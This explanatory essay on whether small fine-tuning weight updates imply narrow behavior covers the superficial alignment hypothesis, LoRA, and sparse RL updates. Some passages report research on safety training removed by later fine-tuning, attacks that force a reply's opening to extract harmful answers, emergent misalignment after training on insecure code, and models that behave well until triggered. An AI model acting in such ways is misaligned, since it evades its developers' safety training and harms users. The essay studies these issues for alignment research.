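# Does a small fine-tuning update mean a narrow behavior?

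## What the claim says and why it is made

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anything a developer teaches a model, such as French grammar or a habit of refusing certain requests, is stored in those weights.

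Training has two broad stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and after each batch an optimizer slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. The resulting base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. It can have the knowledge to answer a question without the habit of answering and then stopping. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives an example from Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B. After the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to name the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

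Post-training teaches habits of that kind and much else. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes those with high reward scores more likely. When the reward comes from human judgments, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference optimization uses pairs of answers and makes the one raters preferred more likely relative to the one they rejected. Developers use these methods to improve mathematics and coding, and also to instil refusals, honesty and tone, which people in the field often group under "alignment".

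Subtracting the weights before such training from the weights after it gives the update:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

Fine-tuning is any training that starts from an already trained model, and its updates are often small. For instance, RL can leave most weights unchanged, and removing about 3 percent of a model's weights can be enough to disrupt its refusals. Some people conclude from facts like these that fine-tuned behavior holds only near its training data.

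### The inference, step by step

Laid out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Post-training changes a model's weights very little.
2. A change that small has room only for a surface rule, one tied to the look of the training examples.
3. Pretrained knowledge has no such limit and carries over to unfamiliar inputs.
4. Therefore, on unfamiliar inputs, the trained behavior will fail while the model's knowledge and skill remain.

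The conclusion matters most for safety training. If it holds, a model keeps its abilities but loses its restraint in exactly the situations nobody thought to test.

Few people make the whole argument. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Can Native Safety Travel?* They note that post-training uses a comparatively small dataset and a limited training budget, and often changes the weights only modestly. They infer that the model may learn safe behavior "at the surface level". Their worry, though, is about what later training does to that behavior. They gave a model with 1.7 billion weights ordinary safety post-training, then fine-tuned it on grade-school mathematics, and the average success rate of attacks on its safety rose by 11.58 percentage points. The rate rose by only 5.00 points in a second version, which had earlier been trained to respond to safety prompts under the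 supervision of a teacher model with safety built into its pretraining. This experiment compares training methods, so it cannot isolate the effect of a small update. The more robust version was also an ordinary pretrained model that acquired its safety afterwards, which suggests that a behavior isn't fragile simply because it was learned after pretraining.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, likewise warn that safety from post-training alone "may remain shallow and fragile". In one experiment, they built a synthetic world of drugs and health outcomes and trained a small model from scratch on text that listed each drug's effects, including harmful ones, but never stated which drugs cause a given harmful outcome. The model could still infer the missing statements. After SFT it refused direct requests for them, but when the researchers forced the opening of its reply, it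 gave harmful answers in up to 30.60 percent of cases. After a round of harmless fine-tuning, the figure was 43.20 percent. In this model of 135 million weights, then, refusal training did not block every way of drawing out harmful knowledge, but the experiment does not link that gap to the size of an update.

Another argument for the same conclusion comes from the debate over whether an AI's values generalize less far than its knowledge. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that once a system's capabilities start to generalize far beyond its training, its alignment properties will prove shallow and fail to follow. He argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, so capabilities fall into what he calls an attractor well, but no comparable well draws a system's goals toward what people want. He compares this to evolution, which selected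 apes for reproduction but produced humans who invented condoms. Because the argument rests on what training rewards, it would be no weaker if post-training rewrote every weight.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of that debate, quotes a related argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky that reality corrects a false belief but not a goal that matches the training objective on the cases tested and departs from it elsewhere. The review lists Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge among the opponents, and cites Millidge for an essay whose title states that alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomously future systems will learn. These arguments do not depend on how far the weights moved either.

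So the inference from a small update to a narrow behavior is mostly implied. Writers on fine-tuning start from the small update and conclude that later training can erase a model's safety. Writers on AI values conclude that behavior can fail in new situations, but they start from different premises. A reader of both may well connect the small update to failure in new situations without noticing that this connection needs its own argument.

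### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known related claim is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, totaling about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges compared its replies with those of commercial systems on 300 test prompts, and rated them equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases.

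People cite this result as evidence that alignment is superficial, which is easily misread as "narrow". If anything, the experiment suggests that the effect was not narrow. Zhou and colleagues looked separately at 20 test prompts whose format resembled nothing in the training set. They judged 45 percent of the replies excellent and 20 percent failures, compared with 50 and 12 percent in their main sample of 50 prompts. Twenty prompts is a very small sample, but a thousand examples seem to have taught a manner of answering that extended to kinds of request the examples did not contain. Safety generalized less well. With 13 safety examples in training, the model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse where the intent was implicit.

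Later work has mostly disputed the word "superficial". Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing sets of examples and found that accuracy kept rising as a power of the number of examples. Formatting errors leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. They also give a reason to distrust preference ratings on some tasks. Llama-3 8B solved 14.7 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems after training on the 1,000 LIMA examples, and 46.5 percent after training on 1,000 mathematics examples. Yet GPT-4o, judging with the LIMA prompt, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4 percent of the time.

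*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model gains when training adapts only its final output layer. These gains were enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but the model still fell short of the fully aligned model on mathematics and on a test of truthfulness.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle what the hypothesis means. They observe that its supporters had been offering three different kinds of evidence: adaptation needs few examples, it needs changes to few weights, or it needs only a good prompt. All three, they argue, are ways of finding a short program. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, with access to a model's weights θ, as

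C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program P for which score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ

where P_θ is the program running with access to those weights. The hypothesis then says that for many hard tasks this length is small. On the mathematics problems, a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough to bring the 32-billion-weight Olmo3 model to 72.2 percent, when no unadapted model in the study had scored above 29.6. (The shortest programs in the study were mostly compressed prompts, so this is not a measurement of a weight update.) Reaching a model's best score could take far more: about 6.2 gigabytes for the smaller SmolLM3 on the same task. How superficial adaptation looks therefore depends on the performance one asks for.

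Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task as including a fixed probability distribution over inputs, and a program's score is an average over that distribution. Two programs of equal length and equal score could therefore behave quite differently on inputs outside it. So even the most careful version of the hypothesis does not establish whether a behavior taught by a small update extends to unfamiliar inputs.

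### Three things that "shallow" can mean

At least three properties go by the name "shallow" in this literature, and they come apart.

A behavior is narrow if it fails on inputs unlike the training data. It is fragile if a later change to the weights easily removes it. Training may also add no new knowledge, meaning it only brings out what the model could already do.

Imagine three receptionists at a hotel. Anna speaks no Japanese, but as a child she memorized one welcome speech in it. The speech was new to her then and she will never forget it, but it doesn't help her with any other sentence, so her skill is narrow but not fragile. Bruno learned the rules of Italian pronunciation last month, having known none of them before. He can read aloud any Italian name in the guest book, including names he has never seen, but a few weeks of Spanish lessons will make him mix up all the rules. His skill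 is broad and newly learned, but fragile. Claire grew up speaking French, and the manager asked her to use it with every guest. She has done so for twenty years, on any subject. The instruction taught her no French, and the behavior it produced is neither narrow nor fragile.

The inference depends on how much the weights change, but much of the evidence offered for it uses "shallow" or "superficial" in other senses. When Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, describe current alignment as shallow and superficial, they mean that further fine-tuning or a hostile prompt breaks it. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* is about how much knowledge alignment adds. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) uses "shallow" for safety training that alters a model's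 probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of its reply. Such a model begins with a refusal and looks safe in ordinary testing, but the protection fails if anything makes the reply open differently. This is a real form of narrowness, but it concerns where in the reply the probabilities change, not how much the weights change.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers have located components tied to refusal inside particular models. This supports the idea that some refusal behavior is modular, but the survey cautions that it does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added to an otherwise unchanged system.

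### The best case on each side

In favor of the inference, capacity does set a limit. An update that someone could write down in b bits can select among at most 2^b different models, so it cannot hold the answers to many more than b unrelated yes-or-no cases. A small update has to be something compact, and a compact rule may key on a superficial cue, such as the phrasing of the requests in the training set. Training applies no pressure against a cue that works on every training example and fails elsewhere. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* gives this worry a sharper form: a small set of well-behaved examples is also consistent with an actor who behaves well until some trigger arrives, and a base model has met plenty of deceptive actors in its training text. (The essay exempts RLHF from the argument.)

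The same arithmetic can also count against the claim, because a broad rule can take less information to specify than a narrow one. Compare "refuse to help with poisons" with "refuse to help with poisons if the request is in English and reads like a chat message". The second needs everything the first needs, plus a test for the condition, so a small update may be more likely to encode the first. The update also doesn't need to encode the concept of a poison, because the model already learned it in pretraining. A small change that connects an existing general concept to refusal would apply wherever the concept does. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain produces broad misbehavior, is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning teaches only local rules.

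The argument for breadth also has a weak point. A condition needs almost no extra capacity if the pretrained network already computes it and has behavior that depends on it, and the network might already represent an actor who is good until triggered in this way. Training also follows gradients from the current weights rather than searching for the shortest rule. The capacity argument does rule out a long list of memorized exceptions, but only experiments can show which compact rule a model ends up with.

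A small change to a model's weights is also weaker evidence of a small effect than it looks. Chen and colleagues changed the weights of three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, by matched distances in different directions. In a random direction, performance on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety stayed nearly flat over a certain range of distances. In the worst direction they could find, all four collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. The experiment tested damage to the models rather than teaching them a behavior, but it shows that the size of a weight change can be a very poor guide to how broad its effects are.

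To judge a claim that a small update means a narrow behavior, a reader should first check how the update is small. It may have left most weights unchanged, moved all of them a short distance, or moved them in only a few independent directions, and an update that is small by one of these measures can be large by another. The reader should then check what kind of experiment supports the claim. Removing weights shows what a behavior depends on now, and further training shows how easily it disappears. Testing whether small updates produce narrow behavior requires varying the size of the update and measuring how broadly the behavior appears. Finally, the reader should check which inputs the researchers tested. New questions of a familiar type reveal little about breadth, so the inputs have to differ from the training data in some stated way. The model must also still be competent on those inputs,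 because otherwise researchers can't tell whether only the trained behavior failed or the model failed in general.

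## Measuring how small an update is

Most of a language model's weights are in a few hundred matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. When the model processes a token, each layer represents the token as a list of a few thousand numbers, x, and multiplies x by a matrix W to get a new list, Wx. Fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, so the layer's output for the same x changes by ΔWx. People call ΔW small in at least five senses, and inferring a narrow behavior from each sense requires a different extra assumption.

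### Five measures

The norm of an update is its overall length:

‖ΔW‖ = √(sum of all squared entries of ΔW)

An update with a norm of 5 is a large change to a matrix whose norm is 10 but a slight one to a matrix whose norm is 500, so it often makes more sense to report the relative norm, ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖. The norm of the update limits how far it can move a layer's output, because ‖ΔWx‖ is never larger than ‖ΔW‖ · ‖x‖. But this limit is the same for all inputs of equal length, whether or not they resemble the training data. A small norm would imply a narrow behavior only if the update's effect were concentrated on inputs like the training data, which the definition of the norm doesn't require.

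Two updates with the same norm can also change a matrix's output by very different amounts. For example, if a 4096 by 4096 matrix has random entries of typical size 0.02 and an update's entries all have size 0.0001, the update's relative norm is 0.5 percent. If the update's entries have random signs, the output for an input of all ones changes by about 0.5 percent. If they are all positive, they add up instead of canceling, and the output changes by about 32 percent.

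The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in it. A standard procedure, the singular value decomposition, splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along a direction v, multiplies it by a number σ (the singular value), and adds the result to the output along a direction u. The rank is the number of pieces with σ above zero. Many of those pieces may be tiny, so researchers often report an effective rank, which gives them little weight. One common version converts the singular values into shares, pᵢ = σᵢ / (sum of all σ), and computes

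effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

An update with one singular value of 100 and ninety-nine of 0.01 has rank 100 but an effective rank of about 1.1.

A rank-1 update can push a layer's output in only one direction, but it does so for every input that has some component along the update's input direction, v. A rank-1 update will therefore produce a narrow behavior if v corresponds to the formatting of the training prompts, but it may produce a very broad one if v corresponds to the model's existing representation of a dangerous request.

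For sparsity, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, use this definition:

update sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / (number of weights)

A weight counts as unchanged here if it moved by no more than 0.00001. The result also depends on bf16, the 16-bit number format in which most large models run, because it is too coarse to record very small changes. A sparse update would be narrow if the changed weights did nothing on unfamiliar inputs. This is true of some weights. A token's row in the model's input table matters only when that token appears, and a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. In an ordinary layer, though, every weight helps process every token.

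The number of trained parameters is how many numbers the optimizer could set. It can be far lower than the number of weights that change, since a fixed formula can use a few trained numbers to change weights throughout a model. Inferring a narrow behavior from a low count requires assuming that having few adjustable numbers favors local rules. But the only thing a low count clearly rules out is memorizing a long list of cases, which would itself be a very narrow behavior.

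The last measure is information, the number of bits in the shortest description of the update for someone who already has the original model. This can't be computed exactly, but upper bounds are easy to find. An update of thirteen 16-bit parameters contains at most 208 bits, not counting the fixed recipe for applying them. Another approach is to estimate how much information the training data could provide. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments from an AI company, estimates that memorizing typical SFT text takes at most about 1 bit per token. In policy gradient, a common form of RL, each answer gets a single score, which provides only about 1 bit. A run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each would then provide at most about 320,000 bits.

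The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts during its RL training, so by this estimate the rewards supplied about 5.3 million bits. Yet Mukherjee and colleagues found that 14 percent of its weights had changed, or tens of billions of numbers. Most of the information in those changes can't be about the reward. Much of it presumably comes from which answers the model happened to sample. Few bits would imply a narrow behavior only if broad rules took longer to describe than narrow ones, but in the poisons example the broad rule was shorter to describe.

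### Two updates of equal length

It is easy to build two updates that these measures rank in opposite order. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, which has 16,777,216 entries, one update could add 0.064 to each diagonal entry and change no others, while another could add 0.001 to every entry.

The diagonal update changes 4,096 entries, or 0.024 percent of the matrix, and has rank 4,096, the highest possible. The uniform update changes every entry and has rank 1. Both have a norm of 4.096 and can be specified with a single number, so they are the same size by norm and parameter count despite being at opposite extremes of sparsity and rank.

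Neither update has local effects. The diagonal update adds 6.4 percent of every input to the output. The uniform update sums the input's entries, multiplies the total by 0.001 and adds the result to every number in the output, so the output stays the same only if the input's entries sum to zero.

Real updates can also be both sparse and high-rank. In four RL-trained models, Mukherjee and colleagues found average update ranks between 99.2 and 99.8 percent of the maximum, although most weights had not changed. A sparse update therefore need not be confined to a few directions. But the high rank doesn't show that the updates were rich or complicated, because scattering a modest number of changes across a matrix gives it high rank almost automatically.

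### How LoRA makes an update small

Much of the evidence about small updates comes from low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original matrix and trains two thin ones beside it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank that the developer allows, and α is a scaling constant. B starts out as all zeros, so training begins from the unmodified model. The product BA has as many entries as W, but the optimizer sets only r(m + n) numbers. For the 4096 by 4096 matrix this comes to:

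- 8,192 trained parameters at rank 1, or 0.05 percent of the matrix
- 65,536 at rank 8, or 0.39 percent
- 524,288 at rank 64, or 3.1 percent.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 2,048 trains as many numbers as the matrix contains, but the update can have at most half of full rank. A rank-1 update is usually not sparse, because multiplying a column by a row generally fills the entire matrix with nonzero values.

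The low rank of a LoRA update is chosen before training. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, starts from earlier evidence that pretrained models can learn well within a small random subspace of their weights. It hypothesizes that fine-tuning updates have a low "intrinsic rank" and builds this into the method as a constraint. If someone trains a refusal habit with rank-8 LoRA and then observes that the update has rank 8, they have only measured the setting they chose. If the training succeeds, it shows that a rank-8 change was enough to produce the habit on the tests they ran, but not that unrestricted training would have found such a change, let alone that the habit is simple or local.

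Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Rank-1 LoRA reached 86.8 percent accuracy. Full fine-tuning, in which the optimizer may change every weight, reached 87.5 percent with updates whose effective rank was above 400. The rank of an update therefore doesn't depend on the skill alone. It also varies with LoRA's scaling constant, α. When they allowed a rank of 768, the effective rank stayed below 100 with α fixed at 8, and rose above 100 when they set α to twice the rank.

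Full fine-tuning on code apparently does not tend toward low-rank updates on its own. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 on up to 20 billion tokens of Python and counted the directions needed to explain 90 percent of the variance in each update. At their earliest checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, the count was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it grew with more data. They caution that a high rank may partly reflect directions that do nothing useful, because adding faint random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spectrum of singular values. A low-rank solution could also exist without ordinary training finding it, and they did not run this analysis on models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

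### Well-known updates on one scale

Parameter counts at least allow a rough comparison between updates that people describe in different terms. The smallest entry below is from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), in which Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues improved a model's grade-school mathematics by training 13 numbers. The GPT-3 figure is from a review, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026).

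| Update | Count | Share of model's weights | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest adapter on Qwen2.5-7B in the main results of Morris and colleagues | 13 | 0.0000002% | trained parameters |
| A larger adapter on the same model | 100,352 | 0.001% | trained parameters |
| Rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B (Thinking Machines) | about 3 million | 0.04% | trained parameters |
| LoRA on GPT-3 175B (*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*) | 37.7 million | 0.02% | trained parameters |
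| Rank-256 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B (Thinking Machines) | 700 million | 9% | trained parameters |
| RL that changes 5–30% of a 7B model, the range in Mukherjee and colleagues | 350 million to 2.1 billion | 5–30% | weights that changed |
| Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 100% | trained parameters |

A "sparse" update that changes 350 million to 2.1 billion weights is therefore roughly 120 to 700 times as large as a "low-rank" rank-1 LoRA update with 3 million parameters. Numbers for one can't simply be used in an argument about the other. The comparison reverses if one counts changed weights in both cases, as the last column shows. Before rounding, rank-1 LoRA on every layer changes nearly all the entries in the matrices it adapts, many more than a sparse RL update does.

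Training the same number of parameters doesn't guarantee equal learning either. Thinking Machines compared training about 0.25 billion LoRA parameters in a model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, with training 0.24 billion in its feedforward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. The attention version learned noticeably worse.

### How LoRA differs from full fine-tuning

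Work since 2024 suggests that LoRA updates are not just compressed copies of what full fine-tuning would have learned, although the early results need some qualification. If so, it matters more which method an experiment used.

In the best-known comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning, Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2 on programming and mathematics. After four passes through a set of programming questions and answers, the model solved 35.8 percent of test problems with rank-16 LoRA, 41.7 percent at rank 64 and 49.8 percent at rank 256. Full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7 percent. They also tested how much the models had forgotten, using three benchmarks of common sense and elementary science. The model averaged 41.4 percent on these after full fine-tuning on the same programming data, and 50.9 percent after rank-64 LoRA.

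Whether LoRA "learns less" than full fine-tuning depends on the setup. Thinking Machines varied the rank from 1 to 512, tuned the learning rate for each condition and applied LoRA to all layers. With this setup, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in SFT until the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. In RL on mathematics, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The shortfall in 2024 was therefore probably due in large part to training small adapters on more data than they had capacity for. That shortfall was also in performance on the trained task, which is separate from how far the learned behavior extends.

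The finding that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning also has exceptions, which the structure of the updates may explain. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular directions of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing strong directions. LoRA often added strong new directions unlike any of the originals, which they call intruder dimensions. A direction in the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity to every original direction falls below a chosen threshold. They found intruders in Llama-2 at LoRA ranks up to 256, but none in a mathematics model trained at rank 2,048.

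They then tested the effect of shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix. In a rank-256 mathematics model, shrinking these intruders to 30 percent of their strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1 percent. At rank 16, the same change reduced forgetting by 46.5 percent but lowered accuracy by 15 percent, so accuracy sometimes depends on the intruders. Shrinking neighboring original directions in RoBERTa made forgetting worse. At high learning rates, LoRA could cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning. When they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA, especially at low ranks.

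Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on tasks such as comparing pairs of sentences, then measured its forgetting on web pages, news and books. Low-rank updates had changed the model's predictions on this very different text. Low rank therefore did not confine the updates' effects to familiar inputs, though this is not the same as the trained behavior itself spreading.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, studied a behavior that did spread. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws that the examples didn't mention, then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time after low-rank LoRA and 0.3 percent of the time after full SFT on the same data. LoRA had shifted the model's activations toward a direction associated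 with misaligned answers, while full SFT had shifted them away from it. No LoRA rank they tried produced that reversal, so they conclude that LoRA does not just turn into full SFT as the rank rises. They also reject the norm of the update as the explanation.

In this case, the method that trained far fewer parameters had the broader effect. However, the rates are low, the work covers one model family, and some results come from a single training run. The pattern also depends on the data. When the training examples were openly harmful medical advice, full SFT produced misaligned answers to more than 20 percent of the same unrelated questions.

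## Reading the sparse updates that reinforcement learning leaves

LoRA makes an update small by design, but reinforcement learning (RL) can leave most of a model's weights unchanged even when all of them are trainable. Whether this sparsity is evidence of a narrow behavior depends on why those weights don't change. It would be better evidence than a small LoRA update if they don't change because RL targets only a small part of the network.

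### What the released models show

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten publicly released RL models with the models they started from. Between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of the weights had moved by no more than 0.00001. In models that had gone through SFT, the figure was 6 to 15 percent. None of the RL runs used a technique meant to keep updates sparse. The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share of changed entries in almost every weight matrix. The layer normalization weights, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, hardly changed.

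"RL" is a broad label here. Four of the seven algorithms compared (DPO, ORPO, KTO and SimPO) are preference methods that learn from a fixed collection of answers, and they account for six of the ten models. The other four models generated their own answers during training, as RL usually implies. Training left 68.5, 77.0, 80.8 and 86.0 percent of their weights unchanged, so the sparsity isn't limited to preference methods.

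Sparse updates also occur outside RL. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute them mainly to training on text to which the model already assigns high probability, which requires little change to the weights. After SFT on its own correct answers, a Qwen mathematics model had 91.2 percent of its weights unchanged. Two models trained with DPO on answers unlike their own had only 6.8 and 7.7 percent unchanged. Many RL runs penalize drift from the starting model, but this made almost no difference: 69.8 percent of weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8 percent without it. Some of these comparisons use public models that may differ in more than their training data, so they don't fully isolate the cause.

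The percentages also depend on the tolerance. In bf16, neighboring values are closer together for small weights than for large ones, so a weight below about 0.002 can move to the next value and still be within a tolerance of 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, therefore count a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is identical. By this test, 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged in their RL models and 0.6 to 18.8 percent in their SFT models. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, applied the fixed tolerance to two of the same RL models and got much higher figures (the last two rows below). In the first three rows, which come from Mukherjee and colleagues, the stricter test is a tolerance of 0.00000001.

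| Released model | Algorithm | Unchanged within 0.00001 | Unchanged by a stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral-7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | GRPO | 70.3% | 45.5% |

Under the stricter test, RL still tends to leave more weights unchanged than SFT does, but individual models can be exceptions. Wu and colleagues list an SFT model with 60.4 percent of its weights unchanged and an RL model with 46.5 percent.

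Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the weights that had changed would be enough to match the full run. They recorded which weights had changed by the end of a run, then repeated the training from the same starting model with all the others frozen. The restricted model did slightly better than the one from the first run, averaging 41.9 against 40.3 percent on a set of reasoning tests after DPO, and 72.2 against 69.8 percent on mathematics after PRIME, an RL algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps. The two models had the same values for 94.0 percent of weights after DPO and 90.5 percent after PRIME. With a tolerance of 0.0001, all their weights matched.

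So the training did not depend on updating the other weights. The close match between the two models is less striking than it sounds, though, because most weights were frozen in one run and barely moved in the other, so they were bound to match. The looser tolerance is also 200 times the peak learning rate in these runs. Since a weight moves by roughly the learning rate in one step, a difference could build up over many steps without exceeding the tolerance.

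### How rounding makes dense training look sparse

An RL update can be sparse even when almost every weight has a nonzero gradient, the signal used to adjust it. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports this result for five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The models were trained on mathematics problems using GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples several answers to a question and scores each against the group's average. At each step, about 99 percent of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99 percent had the same bf16 value before and after the step.

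The updates are sparse because of the number format and the optimizer. bf16 has only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighboring values grows with the size of the number. The gap is about 0.0078 for numbers between 1 and 2, and eight times as wide between 8 and 16. The optimizer, Adam, divides a running average of each weight's gradients by a running measure of their size, so a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate at each step, however large its gradient. RL learning rates are very low. Miahi and Belilovsky used 0.000003, and training became unstable above about 0.000005.

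Take a weight stored as roughly 0.02:

- In this range, neighboring bf16 values are 2⁻¹³, or about 0.000122, apart.
- The weight rounds back to its old value until it has moved more than half that distance, about 0.000061.
- At 0.000003 per step, that takes 0.000061 / 0.000003 ≈ 20 steps, all in the same direction.

Whether the changes from those 20 steps add up depends on how the weights are stored. Developers usually keep a second copy of the weights in FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing, and round it to bf16 whenever the model runs. Small changes add up in the FP32 copy until the rounded value changes. If the only copy is in bf16, rounding erases each small change as soon as the optimizer makes it, so the weight never moves, even after thousands of steps in one direction.

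A weight of 0.02 is ordinary. The median weight size in the five models was between 0.010 and 0.018, and 95 to 98 percent of weights were large enough for a typical step to be lost to rounding. The learning rate also had the predicted effect. Miahi and Belilovsky raised it from zero over the first 20 steps, and the share of unchanged weights dipped as it rose, then recovered as Adam's running averages settled. Across separate runs, higher learning rates left fewer weights unchanged. Keeping an FP32 copy made little difference from one step to the next. In a model trained that way, more than 99.4 percent of the rounded weights were the same after each step.

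A more direct test is to train in full FP32 precision instead of bf16. Miahi and Belilovsky cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) as finding that this eliminates the sparsity. Zhu and colleagues cite the same paper but write that the sparsity mostly vanishes and that performance on the task does not improve. On either description, most of the weights that look untouched in bf16 had received small changes.

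### From one step to a whole run

Rounding explains the 99 percent figure, which describes a single step, more easily than it explains the figures for released models, which describe entire runs. If a setup keeps an FP32 copy of the weights and training pushes a weight of 0.02 in the same direction for 400 steps, the weight moves by 0.0012, or about ten bf16 values. A weight that ends such a run unchanged must have received much smaller pushes, or pushes that canceled out.

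Random cancellation can explain some of this. If each push is equally likely to go up or down, the typical net movement after 400 steps is √400 = 20 steps' worth, which is about the threshold in the example. Many weights of that size would end the run where they began. After 8,000 steps, the typical net movement would be about 89 steps' worth, more than four times the threshold, so most such weights should have changed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for roughly that many steps, yet Mukherjee and colleagues found 86 percent of its weights unchanged. In a separate PRIME run, the unchanged share fell during training but leveled off near 80 percent.

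This is a rough calculation for one weight size and one learning rate, and a lower rate would narrow the gap. Still, it suggests that rounding and random noise don't fully explain the sparse updates in long runs, and something else seems to keep the net change small for many weights.

### Does the model's geometry decide where changes land?

Zhu and colleagues propose that the structure of the pretrained model is responsible. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. In their account, each RL step keeps the model's outputs close to what they were, and the pretrained weights determine which directions of change allow this. Rounding then hides the smallest changes. They think limited precision amplifies the sparsity but does not cause it, and they point out that the training software accumulates changes in FP32, so small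 changes would not just be lost. When they raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared, as both accounts predict.

They argue that RL avoids the principal directions, meaning the singular directions along which a weight matrix has its strongest effects. RL left these directions and their strengths almost unchanged, while SFT shifted them considerably more, including in a comparison of 14-billion-weight models with similar mathematics performance. RL also changed "principal weights" less often than expected by chance. These are the largest entries in an approximation of the matrix built only from its strongest directions.

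Some of this evidence has a simpler explanation. Principal weights are often large, and rounding hides more changes in large weights. Part of the apparent avoidance could therefore come from the number format. The stability of the strongest directions could partly reflect a smaller update. Zhu and colleagues themselves use a theorem that limits how far the top k directions can rotate:

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

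Here ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of the update, and the denominator is the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th singular values of the original matrix. The upper bound on rotation is smaller for a smaller update, regardless of its direction, so a fair test would compare RL and SFT updates of equal size.

Zhu and colleagues also rotated the weights in selected layers without changing the model's function, then ran RL again. In those layers, the weights that changed overlapped with those changed in an ordinary run only at chance level, while the overlap stayed high in other layers. They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the update. But a rotation also changes which individual entries are small, so rounding would also produce a different pattern of visible changes.

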